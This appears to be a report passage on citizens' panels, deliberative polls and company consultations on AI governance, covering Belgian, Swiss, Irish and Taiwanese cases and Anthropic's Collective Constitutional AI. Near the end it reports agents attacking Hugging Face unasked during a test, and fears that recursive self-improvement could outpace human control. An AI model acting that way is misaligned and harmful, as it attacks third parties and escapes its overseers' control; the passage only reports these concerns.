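Citizens' panels in different countries heard different speakers about AI, so a recommendation that recurs across panels is probably not due entirely to one set of briefings. The comparison is rough because organisers also asked different questions and recruited members in different ways.

The Public AI Voices and Engagement (PAVE) Case Book collects more than 80 projects that involved the public in AI. Connected by Data, a British organisation that campaigns for people to have more say over data and AI, compiled it with several partners and presented it in Geneva in July 2026, at the same summit as the Sheffield campaign. The organisers had put out an open call, Connected by Data's *Citizens' Track on AI Update* (2026), to people who had commissioned, run or studied such projects and who have little reason to nominate failures. The Case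 Book also covers many kinds of participation besides lottery panels, so it does not show how many panels have met or how often they succeed.

Connected by Data's *Towards a Citizens Track on AI Governance* sets out a plan to link local discussions around the world to the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance and to an AI summit in Geneva in 2027. The Case Book is part of that plan. The organisation is also considering a common, multilingual format for recording how each project worked and what it produced. That would help, because panels publish their results in very different forms. For example, a Swiss panel wrote short numbered proposals, while a Belgian one wrote nine long messages full of observations and ideas to explore.

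### Five panels and their members

| Panel | Convener | Members | Length | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2023 (People's Panel on AI) | Connected by Data | 11, by lottery | About a week | What did members make of the AI Fringe, a series of public events on AI? |
| Australia, 2023 | Researchers at the University of Wollongong | 30, by lottery after random invitations | 18 days | When, if ever, should the health system use AI to detect or diagnose disease? |
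| Belgium, February–April 2024 | Foreign ministry, for Belgium's presidency of the EU Council | 60, from 1,170 volunteers | Three weekends | How should AI develop in Europe, what are its risks and opportunities, and what should Europe focus on for five years? |
| Ireland, September–December 2024 | IPPOSI, which brings together patient groups, scientists and industry | 24, from 371 applicants | 12 weeks, with six online sessions and one weekend in person | Should Ireland use more AI in health care? |
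| French-speaking Switzerland, November 2025 | AI centre of EPFL, a federal university in Lausanne, with the University of Geneva | 40, from 177 volunteers | Four days | None set in advance; members chose five issues |

All five panels met in rich countries. Taiwan, which is also rich, has held a separate deliberation, so none of this shows what people in poorer countries would recommend.

The lotteries drew on different pools of people. Belgium's organisers posted 16,200 letters, and 7.2% of the recipients volunteered, according to the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union's *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024). The organisers aimed half the letters at people in less favourable social and economic circumstances, who volunteer less often, and reserved about a third of the places for people aged 16 to 25. In Switzerland, 7,000 letters produced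 734 completed questionnaires and 177 volunteers, or 2.5% of the people contacted. University graduates made up 44% of those who answered the questionnaire and 49% of the volunteers, but the weighted lottery reduced their share of the panel to 37.5%, according to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026).

Any adult living in Ireland could apply to join its citizens' jury on AI in health care, RTÉ reported, and IPPOSI chose the jurors from the applicants instead of sending invitation letters. It balanced the jury by gender, age, location, ethnicity and education, but people who apply are probably more interested in medicine or technology than people who answer a letter, and balancing would not correct for that. The Australian organisers sent invitations at random, and the University of Wollongong's *National Australian Citizens' Jury on Using Artificial Intelligence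 (AI) in Healthcare* describes jurors who closely matched the population on similar characteristics.

### What keeps coming back

The Swiss, Irish and Belgian panels left the fullest records, and their recommendations overlap a good deal.

| Subject | Switzerland | Ireland | Belgium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human responsibility | Limit AI's power to decide on its own | AI works alongside people and never replaces them | People take part throughout a decision, not only at the end |
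| Disclosure | Label works made by humans | Tell patients about the use of AI | Label AI-made images; media and political parties disclose their use of AI |
| Redress | Audit body; authors can refuse the use of their work | Commissioner who handles complaints; penalties for breaches | Penalties for illegal deepfakes and an accessible procedure for victims |
| Education | Courses for all ages, starting in childhood | Public awareness campaigns and staff training | Lessons in schools; campaigns in places such as community centres and retirement homes |
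| Oversight | Federal office for AI | Statutory regulator for AI in health care | European rules and global agreements |

The Belgian panel explained most fully why people should stay responsible. Its members accepted that humans and AI both make mistakes, and some thought AI could make diagnoses more objective. They still wanted a doctor to make the final decision, because a doctor can answer for it afterwards. This reason would still apply if AI became clearly more accurate than doctors at diagnosis. Some patients would then be harmed by errors that the AI would have avoided, and the panel did not say how much of this harm would be acceptable.

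Requiring a person to make the decision also achieves little if that person approves whatever the machine suggests. The Belgian panel anticipated this and asked that doctors stay well trained. It wanted people in every profession to keep enough basic knowledge to take over when an AI system fails, for instance during a cyberattack or a power cut. The Irish jury similarly asked for contingency plans to protect patients if AI systems failed, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector*. Both panels were asking for adaptation, though neither panel's question mentioned preparedness.

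Ireland's jury went furthest on redress. It wanted a regulator to license AI tools, set standards and punish breaches, and a separate, independent commissioner to take complaints from the public and look for weaknesses in how organisations follow the rules. The Swiss panel wanted an independent body to audit AI for ethical compliance, but did not propose a way for individuals to complain about a decision. The Snohomish County panel was closer to the Irish one on this point, because it asked for a right of appeal against harmful automated decisions.

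The two smaller records point the same way. Britain's People's Panel asked for a global body to govern AI, with citizens taking part in it, for training to help people through changes at work, and for the public conversation to continue. The Australian jurors wanted an independently governed charter for AI in health care, protection for patients' choices, proper evaluation of AI tools and public education, as described in *How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?*

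The panels may have agreed partly because their speakers, though different, brought the same ideas. Human oversight and transparency are central to the EU's AI Act and to much official guidance. Some of the agreement also existed before anybody deliberated. In the Swiss survey, conducted before the panel met, 90% of respondents said an AI system should always tell users that they are dealing with a machine. A government could use a poll to find out whether people favour disclosure. Panels are more useful for working out details such as the Irish commissioner's duties, which few people could design while filling in a questionnaire.

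The voting rules also affect how much support a recommendation had. Irish jurors rated each proposal "love it", "like it", "live with it", "lament it" or "loathe it", and a proposal passed if at least 80% of them chose one of the first three (Saintraint, *IPPOSI Citizens' Jury on AI in Healthcare*, 2025). With 24 jurors, that meant 20 votes, which in principle could all have been "live with it". So an 80% vote in Ireland may represent less enthusiasm than one in Snohomish County, although the Irish scale does show which proposals people liked. The jury also produced a minority report to show readers the range of opinion, according to iheed's *Shaping the Future of AI in Healthcare* (2025).

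The Belgian panel approved all nine of its messages almost unanimously, and its report gives the reasons of members who didn't approve them. One member agreed with the content but abstained because he felt he had hardly been able to contribute. The panel also admitted that it had not worked out a full position on AI's effects on the economy and the balance of power, and suggested that another citizens' panel take up the subject.

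### Where the panels part ways

The Swiss and Belgian panels both wanted people to be able to tell human work from AI work, but the Belgians proposed labelling AI work and the Swiss proposed labelling human work. Under the Belgian proposal, companies that follow the law would label their AI work, but someone who makes a deepfake to deceive people would not, and viewers might then trust an unlabelled fake more than before. The Swiss label would use a tamper-proof digital signature as proof. Honest authors have a reason to apply for it, and it does not depend on fraudsters cooperating. However, a signature can show who released a text and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the author wrote it without AI. The Swiss label would therefore also need a way to check how people work, which the proposal does not describe.

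The panels also disagreed about how much AI they wanted. The Irish jury called AI in health care "a defining opportunity for Ireland". LBC's *Citizens' jury calls for statutory regulator to oversee use of AI* (2025) reports that the jury wanted more money and training to introduce it. The Belgians asked for a right of access to AI across Europe and for much larger European investment. The Swiss also wanted wider access, but they rejected an "all-AI" world and said everyone should stay free not to use AI. They proposed more public money for sports clubs, theatre and scouts, to give people reasons to meet in person.

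Some of this difference comes from the questions. A jury considering cancer scans and hospital paperwork is weighing concrete benefits, while a panel considering society as a whole will also think about loneliness and dependence. The level of government matters too. A county's panel asked for a county oversight board, the Irish jury for national bodies, and the Belgian panel for European action and global agreements. Each panel mostly concluded that its convener, or the government closest to the convener, should do more, so the panels offer little guidance on which level of government should deal with AI.

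The Belgian panel was not entirely consistent either. It wanted a human to make the final decision in medicine, but in war it could accept a machine's decision as long as humans had controlled the data and instructions behind it and took responsibility for the result. Members reasoned that AI might hit targets more accurately and spare civilians, and that a machine without emotions might sometimes choose not to fight. They discussed defence in Brussels two years into Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and speakers often referred to that war, which may have made members more willing to trust military AI.

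### How organisers can shape the result

Petit and Oleart (2026), who attended all three weekends of the Belgian panel, make the most detailed criticism of any of these panels. In *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, they argue that the panel gave an appearance of public support to policies that large technology companies had already influenced, which they call "citizenwashing". The organisers asked how AI should develop in Europe, taking for granted that it would. More than 40 experts took part, mostly from research, consulting and business, but trade unions and digital rights groups were missing. When a member pointed out that speakers on military AI kept mentioning Ukraine but not Israel's use of AI in Gaza, a moderator interrupted and moved to the next person, although the expert later briefly addressed the point.

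Petit and Oleart also report that the organisers changed the mix of experts for the last weekend because they thought members had become too critical of AI. The panel's best-known figures come from members rating their agreement with a set of statements, from 1 to 5, at the start and end. Average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8, worry about its development fell from 3.5 to 2.8, and agreement that AI threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5. The organisers took this as confirmation that panels transform people's attitudes. But there was no comparison group, and if the organisers chose the later speakers to counter criticism, those speakers may have caused some of the change.

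The drop on employment is also hard to reconcile with the members' first message, which warns of lost pay, rising unemployment and a threat to many professions. Perhaps members thought these risks were manageable if governments acted, or perhaps those who cared most about jobs did most of the writing.

Petit and Oleart are less convincing about the panel's conclusions. They say its economic ideas mainly called for private investment, low taxes and partnerships with business, with little attention to social or environmental effects. The panel did want investment, and it suggested taxing only the profits from AI so that companies could grow. But it also called the dominance of a few AI companies a possible danger to democracy, considered a universal basic income, and devoted one of its nine messages to AI's use of energy, water and materials. It contradicted the AI Act by asking the EU to treat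 deepfakes as a high risk rather than a low one. *Citizens' panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens and politics*, from the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union, acknowledged some distance between the panel's concerns and the Act. A panel meant only to approve EU policy would probably have avoided such disagreement.

EPFL, which convened the Swiss panel, stood to gain from one of its recommendations. Members asked the government for lasting funds for AI research, and the recipients they named included EPFL, other universities and Apertus, an open AI model that EPFL helped to build. An EPFL professor had given the introduction to AI on the first day and spoken again on the second, and his subjects included open models and Swiss projects. The members may well be right that public research deserves the money. Their proposal also fits what the public already thought,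 since 57% of people in the survey trusted universities to develop AI responsibly and only 10% trusted technology companies. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 on a scale that ran to 11, but people who are new to a subject can't easily notice what a speaker has left out. The recommendation would have been more persuasive if the convener had had no stake in the funding.

University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a one-day "stakeholder assembly" on AI held in Edinburgh in spring 2026. It was not a citizens' panel, because its 99 participants came from government, the health service, finance, universities and civic groups as well as the wider public, and the organisers did not choose them by lottery. Their recommendations included long-term funding for the national supercomputer, which the university hosts. They also wanted clearer rules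 on legal responsibility when AI contributes to harm in medical care, and a legal requirement that any private company using Scottish health data show a benefit to the public.

Such an event can be very useful, because people who run hospitals or write budgets know what is practical. It shows what organisations with an interest in AI can agree on in a day, but not what residents would want after studying the subject. The participants seem to have recognised this, since one of their main recommendations was a permanent UK citizens' assembly on AI.

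### Did anyone ask about catastrophe?

None of the conveners asked members specifically to consider catastrophic misuse of AI or a loss of control. The Irish and Australian juries were asked about health care, and the Snohomish County panel had a narrow remit, so their silence on these risks is not evidence of what their members thought about them.

Britain's panel had the best opportunity to discuss the dangers of frontier models, because it met in the week of the government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, which concentrated on them. But its members learned about AI mainly at the AI Fringe, a separate event meant to broaden the discussion beyond frontier safety. The organisers had a sensible reason, since the summit gave little space to other harms and other people. As a result, the members spent most of their time on the subjects the summit had left out. They asked for a global governing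 body, which would be relevant to catastrophic risks, but this request does not show what they thought of those risks.

Belgium and Switzerland are harder to explain this way, because both panels could discuss any risk and chose their own themes. The Belgian panel came fairly close to discussing catastrophic risks. One member's poem for the report compares AI to TNT and the splitting of the atom. The panel wanted international agreements on AI in armed conflict and pointed to existing treaties on nuclear weapons and landmines. It also asked for a joint European defence against AI-assisted cyberattacks and for power to make companies withdraw AI systems from the European market after misuse. Its report does not discuss biological weapons or AI systems that their makers can no longer stop.

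The Belgian members could encounter the idea of losing control of AI in the organisers' list of suggested books and films. It included *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which a ship's computer turns on its crew, and *The Coming Wave*, in which DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman warns that AI could help people create dangerous pathogens. But the organisers kept explanations of how AI works out of the discussions, on the grounds that members' expertise was "social and human, not technological". This makes sense for questions about jobs or schools, but it makes a loss of control harder to judge. Part of that worry is that developers often cannot explain their own models, and without knowing this, members had little beyond films to go on.

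The Swiss evidence is the most informative because the survey shows what a wider group thought beforehand. Of the 734 respondents, 81% were very or extremely concerned about malicious uses such as hacking, 63% about AI becoming too powerful or uncontrollable, and 59% about job losses. Respondents could also name up to two priorities for Swiss policy. About 40% chose preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI (21.3% of all choices), and about 17% chose preventing unemployment and supporting workers (9.1% of all choices).

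The panel's priorities were different. Work was one of its five issues, with four proposals, including a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. To address malicious use, the panel proposed a federal task force on cybercrime. Uncontrollable AI was not one of the five issues and appears only in the preamble, under the motto "AI, good servant, bad master", where members call for limits on AI systems' ability to make decisions on their own. The EPFL AI Center drew the preamble from spontaneous remarks that members made at the end, so at least some of them cared about the subject without prompting. They seem to have had in mind society gradually handing its decisions to machines, rather than a machine resisting its makers.

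Several explanations are possible. The 40 members may have been less worried than the 734 respondents, who were only about a tenth of the people contacted. Members may have become less worried as they learned more, since on average they left with a more favourable view of AI. Or they may have stayed worried but found it easier to write a proposal about retraining than about systems that foreign companies build. The speakers were an AI researcher, two members of parliament and a representative of a technology policy group, and their announced subjects included data security, regulation and Switzerland's digital independence. None of those subjects would have helped members much with a proposal on uncontrollable AI.

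These panels' silence on extreme risks is poor evidence that people stop caring about them after studying AI. Both panels that could choose their themes still asked for faster action. The Swiss members thought AI might be developing too quickly for politics to keep up, and the Belgians wanted the EU to make decisions faster, with better access to experts. To learn what members think about catastrophe, an organiser would have to ask about it and brief them on it, including why some specialists consider it unlikely. The Australian jury's question about when the use of AI would be acceptable is a good model for the wording, because it included the words "if any", which left members free to answer that no use would be.

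## Do governments and AI companies act on what the public tells them?

Advocates of public deliberation often cite Taiwan, which passed a law against scam advertising less than four months after an online deliberation. Criminals there were using deepfakes, AI-made imitations of real people, to sell fake investments in the names of celebrities such as Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Fraud cases had risen from about 29,500 in 2022 to about 38,000 in 2023, according to police data that an opposition legislator quoted in Taipei Times (2024).

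### 447 people on a Saturday afternoon

In March 2024 the Taiwanese government texted 200,000 random phone numbers from 111, its official short number. Only 1,760 people, fewer than one in a hundred, sent back valid replies, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*. The organisers chose participants from these replies to match the population by gender, age and region, and recruited some digital workers separately. They did not match people by education, and about 88% of participants had at least a college degree. They had wanted about half the participants to be people who need a computer or the internet at work, but 93% were.

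An online meeting on the afternoon of March 23 brought together 447 people. Software divided them into 44 groups, shared out the speaking time and encouraged quieter members to talk. The groups then questioned experts. *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, lists the four topics. They concerned how platforms should use AI against false information and whether companies or the government should take charge. None was specifically about fraud or advertising.

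Participants rated each proposal from 0 to 10 before and after the discussions, and the ministry counted any score above 5 as support.

| Proposal | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms should bear primary responsibility | 88.5% | 85.3% |
| The government should bear primary responsibility | 87.2% | 86.2% |
| Large fines for platforms whose misuse of AI harms the integrity of information | 89.9% | 85.5% |
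| Suspend AI systems that break the standards until someone has reviewed and corrected them | 90.4% | 83.5% |
| Platforms should make users label AI-made content | 92.2% | 89.7% |
| Platforms should disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content and data | 83.1% | 55.6% |

Most of these proposals had overwhelming support before anyone had deliberated, so the government could have learned from an ordinary poll that people wanted fines and labels. Participants also didn't have to choose between proposals, so more than 85% could give primary responsibility to the platforms and more than 85% could give it to the government. But a poll would have missed the change in the last row, where support for disclosing algorithms fell by 27.5 percentage points in one afternoon. The ministry does not explain the drop.

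### How much of the law came from the deliberation?

The cabinet approved an anti-fraud bill on May 9, less than seven weeks after the deliberation, and the legislature passed it in July. Winkler Partners' *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan* describes the resulting law, the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act, which requires large platforms to verify who places and pays for each advertisement. Advertisements must carry a disclosure if they show a person's likeness made with AI. Platforms must remove a suspected scam within 24 hours of learning of it, or they may have to compensate victims jointly with the advertiser. Fines go up to NT$10 million (about US$345,000), or higher for serious violations, and the government can slow down or block a platform that keeps violating the law.

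Audrey Tang, then digital minister, gives the deliberation a great deal of credit. Tang has said that more than 85% of participants were happy with a bundle of three ideas, that the rest could live with it, and that it became law two months later. The official results include neither a vote on a bundle nor a question about making platforms pay for victims' losses, one of the law's strongest provisions. The timing is also slightly off, because the bill reached the legislature in May but did not pass until July. In another account, Tang dates the fraud law to July and a separate law on digital signatures to May.

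Much of the content was older than the deliberation. By October 2023, platforms already had to remove suspected investment scams within 24 hours of a police notice or pay a fine (Taipei Times, 2023). Two weeks before the deliberation, Tang told legislators that the ministry would take over the regulation of large advertising platforms. A few days before it, Tang told American visitors that identity checks for political advertisers would extend to all advertisers that year, and that platforms were already liable for losses from investment scams they had knowingly carried (Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, *Conversation with Global Taiwan Institute*). In the same conversation, Tang said the ministry would use the deliberation's result to press for quick passage of the anti-fraud law, with the message "This is what the people across parties already want".

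Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs first announced the results in *The moda hosts online citizens’ deliberative assembly*, which presented them as advice on AI policy and on testing AI models and didn't mention a fraud law. The later official report says only that the views collected correspond to the fraud bill.

The deliberation therefore probably did more to speed up the bill and give it political cover than to shape its content. No party had a majority in the legislature, so evidence of support across parties could have helped the bill pass. But fraud was also deeply unpopular, and Taipei Times (2024) took the bill's quick passage, with little debate, as a sign of broad existing agreement. Nobody can say whether the bill would have taken longer without the deliberation.

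### Did the law work?

*Competing in the Cognitive Domain* (2026) reports that scam advertisements in Taiwan fell from 77,000 a week to fewer than 900, and credits a detection tool that the ministry built. Tang puts the fall in deepfake investment scams at more than 94% and calls the problem "all but solved". Losses have also fallen, though by less. Chang's figures in *Safeguarding Capital Market Resilience* show that fake investments cost victims NT$8.9 billion in August 2024 and less than NT$2 billion in April 2026, a drop of more than three-quarters.

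Several things changed at once, so the law's effect is hard to isolate. The government also amended three other laws, banks and police targeted suspicious accounts, and the stock exchange ran a publicity campaign that put warnings in a pop song and on snack packets. Criminals have also kept trying. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, says it removed 10.9 million scam advertisements in Taiwan between March 2024 and mid-July 2026, according to the Taiwanese government's *Ministry of Digital Affairs Strengthens Efforts to Combat Fraud at the Source*.

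Opposition politicians think the government has been too soft. In September 2026 they said people had lost NT$164.3 billion to fraud in two years, 90% of scam advertisements came from Meta's platforms and the average fine was only NT$31,000 per case (SETN, *詐騙2年狂撈1643億！藍營批Meta賺黑心錢 曝數發部每案「平均罰3.1萬」*). Fines have started to rise, however. SETN also reported that the ministry fined Meta NT$5 million twice on a single day in August, once over the rule on AI-made likenesses. Meta replied that it deals with more than 99% of cases in time.

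### Three counts of the same 149 proposals

Climate policy has a longer record, and its most debated case is the French Citizens' Convention on Climate. President Emmanuel Macron set it up after the yellow vest protests, which had begun over a fuel tax. From October 2019 to June 2020, 150 people chosen by lottery worked out how France could cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030 without treating poorer people unfairly. Macron had promised that their proposals would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations.

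Macron accepted 146 of the members' 149 proposals. The three he rejected included a lower speed limit on motorways and a tax on dividends. In March 2021, while a climate bill was before parliament, the environmental news site Reporterre compared the proposals with what the government was doing. Three years later, the researchers Alina Averchenkova, Arnaud Koehl and Graham Smith took more time over their own count and included measures outside the climate law.

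| Who counted | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Macron, June 2020 | The president agreed to take the proposal forward | 98% |
| Reporterre, March 2021 | The government kept the proposal as members wrote it | About 10% |
| Averchenkova and colleagues, 2024 | The government carried it out in full | About 20% |
| Averchenkova and colleagues, 2024 | The government carried it out in full, in part or in another form | About 70% |

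The proposal on domestic flights shows how the same measure can count as a success or a failure depending on who is counting. The members wanted to end flights on routes where a satisfactory low-carbon alternative took less than four hours. The law set the limit at two and a half hours by train, which ended only a handful of routes. Macron could say he had accepted the idea even though, by Reporterre's reckoning, he had gutted it. The members mostly agreed with Reporterre, and in early 2021 they gave the government's response an average grade of 3.3 out of 10.

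The count also depends on when it is made, since a government may carry out a proposal years later or repeal it. Every count gives a minor labelling rule the same weight as compulsory home renovation, so a government could adopt most of the proposals and still leave out most of the emission cuts.

A high share of adopted proposals also isn't proof of influence, because some would have happened anyway, as in Taiwan. The best evidence on this comes from Spain, where Joan Font, Graham Smith and colleagues (2018) followed 571 proposals from participatory processes in towns. They found that cheap proposals, and those that did not challenge existing policy, were much more likely to be adopted, a pattern they called "cherry-picking". A panel can therefore raise its adoption rate by proposing only cheap changes that fit existing policy.

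The most encouraging international figures may be too high. In 2020 the OECD found that, for about three-quarters of the panels it had data on, authorities had carried out more than half of the recommendations. But it had this data for only 55 of nearly 300 panels, and an authority that shelves a report has little reason to track what happened to it.

### How Anthropic turned votes into training

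A company can act on public input faster than a parliament, because it can put the input directly into a model. Anthropic tried this in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment.

The company already used Constitutional AI, a method in which developers write a list of principles, the constitution. The model first criticises and rewrites its own answers to fit the principles, and developers train it on the rewritten answers. An AI model then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a given principle. These choices replace many human ratings in the next stage of training, which rewards the model for giving the kind of answers that were picked.

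Anthropic had written its standard constitution itself. For the experiment, 1,002 American adults, who roughly matched the population by age, gender, income and region, helped write another. They used Polis, an online tool where people agree with, disagree with or pass on short statements. Participants could also add their own statements but could not reply to anyone else's. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, and participants added 1,127 more. Participants cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each, so each person judged only a small part of the list.

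Polis grouped participants by how they voted and found two camps, which nevertheless agreed on most things. To select statements, the researchers used a score that multiplies the level of agreement in each group:

score = (A₁ + 1)/(N₁ + 2) × (A₂ + 1)/(N₂ + 2)

A is the number of people in a group who agreed with the statement, and N is the number who voted on it. The added 1 and 2 keep a statement with few votes from getting an extreme score. With many votes, a statement supported by 85% of each group scores about 0.72. A statement supported by 95% of one group and 40% of the other scores only 0.38, even though more than two-thirds of all voters would support it if the groups were the same size.

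The researchers removed duplicates and unusable statements, kept those with high scores, merged similar ones and rewrote them in the form the training needed. For example, a statement that AI should be accessible to people with disabilities became an instruction to choose the response that is most accessible to them. They left out two opposing statements because the groups disagreed on them. One put the common good above individual rights, and the other put individual liberty above collective welfare. About half the ideas in the public constitution matched those in Anthropic's own. The public version put more weight on impartiality and accessibility, and more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid.

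Huang and colleagues then trained two small models in the same way, one on each constitution. The models performed about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who talked to them found them equally helpful and harmless. The public model showed less bias on a test that covers nine social characteristics, such as age, disability and religion. The test measures whether a model relies on stereotypes to answer questions about people when the text doesn't give enough information. On contentious subjects, the public model tended to reframe the matter positively where the standard model refused to answer.

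*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) takes the result as a sign that more democratic training is possible, but objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly addresses this objection, because either camp could block a statement. But it protects only minorities large enough to show up as a camp, and people with a rare disability or a small religion would not. Anthropic and its partner also chose the cut-off and merged and rewrote the statements, so they had considerable influence over the final text.

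A model may not follow a principle even if the public voted for it. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had previously checked this for each principle separately. Its researchers tested their own models and found that they followed rules about what to avoid better than rules about what to do. This is a problem for a public constitution made up largely of rules about what to do.

### What the companies still use

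The experiment had a small effect on Anthropic's products. In March 2024 the company added one principle from it, on understanding and accessibility for people with disabilities, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. Anthropic reported that this reduced stereotyping. It did not adopt the whole public constitution.

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a long document that explains how Claude should behave and why. The company said it had asked for comments from earlier Claude models and from outside experts in fields such as law, philosophy and theology. It did not describe a new public vote or credit the 2023 vote. The document includes some of the public's ideas, such as even-handedness, but these were already common in the field, so there is no good evidence that the public input shaped it.

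OpenAI began by funding outside experiments in democratic decisions about AI behaviour. In 2023 it offered ten grants of $100,000 each, and nearly 1,000 teams applied. The winning projects included video discussions, ways to draw general principles from individual cases, and work with participants in Taiwan. OpenAI said from the start that the results would not bind it. In August 2025 it asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge its models' answers. It compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, found that the two mostly agreed, and changed some passages where they didn't. It explained which suggestions it had adopted and which it had held back, so outsiders can trace at least part of the public's influence. But the company still decided which disagreements deserved a change.

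Meta has consulted the most people. Its community forums are deliberative polls run with the same Stanford laboratory that worked on the Taiwanese event. In 2022, more than 6,000 people in 32 countries discussed bullying in virtual reality. In 2023, about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed AI chatbots. Another forum, on AI agents, covered five countries, including India and Nigeria. Most participants in the chatbot forum accepted that a chatbot could draw on past conversations as long as it told the user. The forums produced better evidence of considered opinion than a quick online vote. Meta says they inform its work, but it is hard to trace any particular product decision to them.

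None of the three companies asked the public about the decisions with the most money at stake, such as whether to build a more powerful model or when to release it.

### The Irish proposal

Ireland has a stronger tradition of acting on what its citizens' panels recommend. In 2017, 64% of the members of a national citizens' assembly voted to allow abortion for any reason early in pregnancy, and the following year 66% of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban. Referendums also let voters overrule both the assembly and the government. In March 2024, they rejected two changes on the family and care that were based on another assembly's proposals, which the government had reworded.

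A committee of the Irish parliament wants a citizens' assembly on AI. It first called for one in an interim report with 85 recommendations, described in Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics*, and repeated the call in its second interim report on June 9, 2026. The committee's vice chair, James Geoghegan, argued that AI will affect every sector of the economy and that earlier assemblies had "generated real momentum for action", according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Geoghegan's party is in the governing coalition, so the proposal has some support within the government. But the government does not appear to have responded publicly, and only it and parliament can set up such an assembly.

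If governments do set up an assembly on AI, its terms will matter as much as the decision to hold it. The parliamentary resolution behind the 2016 assembly obliged the government to respond to every recommendation. The 2024 health care jury, run by a patient organisation, could not expect the same. A national assembly usually takes months to set up and months more to hold its meetings, and a parliamentary committee then tends to examine its report. An assembly that began in 2027 might not get a government response until 2028 or later.

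### Consultation after the decision

The most common criticism of public consultation is that officials and companies use it to make a settled decision look democratic. The American planner Sherry Arnstein made the classic version of this argument in 1969. On her "ladder" of participation, consultation counts as tokenism if nothing guarantees that the people in charge will take notice. Petit and Oleart make a recent version of the same criticism, calling the practice "citizenwashing."

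The Taiwanese deliberation gives the critics some evidence. The minister had a use for the result before the participants met. During the afternoon, the share of participants who trusted the ministry rose by 9.2 percentage points, to 68.2%. Taking part seems to improve people's opinion of the organiser, and it could do that even if the organiser did not intend to listen.

But a government isn't necessarily being dishonest when it asks whether people support a plan it already has, since elected ministers are supposed to have plans. A better test is whether an unwelcome answer could have changed the plan. That is at least possible in Taiwan, where support for compulsory disclosure of algorithms collapsed and the fraud law's main duties for platforms do not include it. We would know more if the ministry had published its draft bill before March 23, because anyone could then have compared it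 with the May 9 version. Publishing the existing plan first takes almost no effort, and it would help with any later panel too.

The usual way to stop governments from shelving the public's recommendations without a response is to require a reply. Ireland has used this requirement, and the German-speaking region of Belgium has gone further. Since 2019, a permanent citizens' council there has chosen the topics for panels, which prevents the government from asking only the questions it likes. The regional parliament must debate the recommendations with the panel members and give reasons for any it rejects. A duty to reply does not guarantee influence, as GM Nation? showed.

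Some reformers would make the recommendations of citizens' panels binding. That would end the charge of tokenism, but it would give power to people whom voters did not elect and cannot remove. Putting a panel's proposal to a referendum avoids this problem, though referendums are too slow and expensive for most questions about AI.

Independent funding addresses a different weakness, that whoever pays can choose the question and the speakers. Foundations paid for the Snohomish assembly, and a panel on AI companies would be much easier to trust if the companies had not picked its experts. But independence can reduce influence, as it did for NanoJury UK. A sensible compromise would be for the decision-maker to set the broad question and commit to a reply by a fixed date, while an independent body holds the money, chooses the speakers and later reports what happened to each recommendation.

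Governments could adopt those terms by law, and companies by contract, for instance by paying the whole budget in advance to an independent trustee and giving the trustee the right to publish everything. So far they have kept control of their own consultations and can end them at any time.

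## Could public deliberation help decide how fast AI advances?

AI companies have asked the public how a chatbot should behave, but not how quickly they should build more powerful ones. In autumn 2026, their leaders raised the question of speed themselves. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to improve its models more slowly so that safety work could keep up.

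Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that, since about the summer, AI had been doing much more of the work of building its own successors. This process, called recursive self-improvement, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, though nobody had asked them to. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that in six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the entire internet.

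He proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly made the same promise about evaluators. He also said that pacing does not mean stopping, as Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. Amodei agrees, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and asked for laws that include speed limits on recursive self-improvement.

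President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". Most Americans seem to disagree. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls in which between 55% and 77% of adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The polls used different wording, and none of those percentages shows how much slower people want it to go.

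### A limit that nobody has set

On November 30, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far superintelligent AI may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

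To measure capability they suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words. A lower perplexity means a better model.

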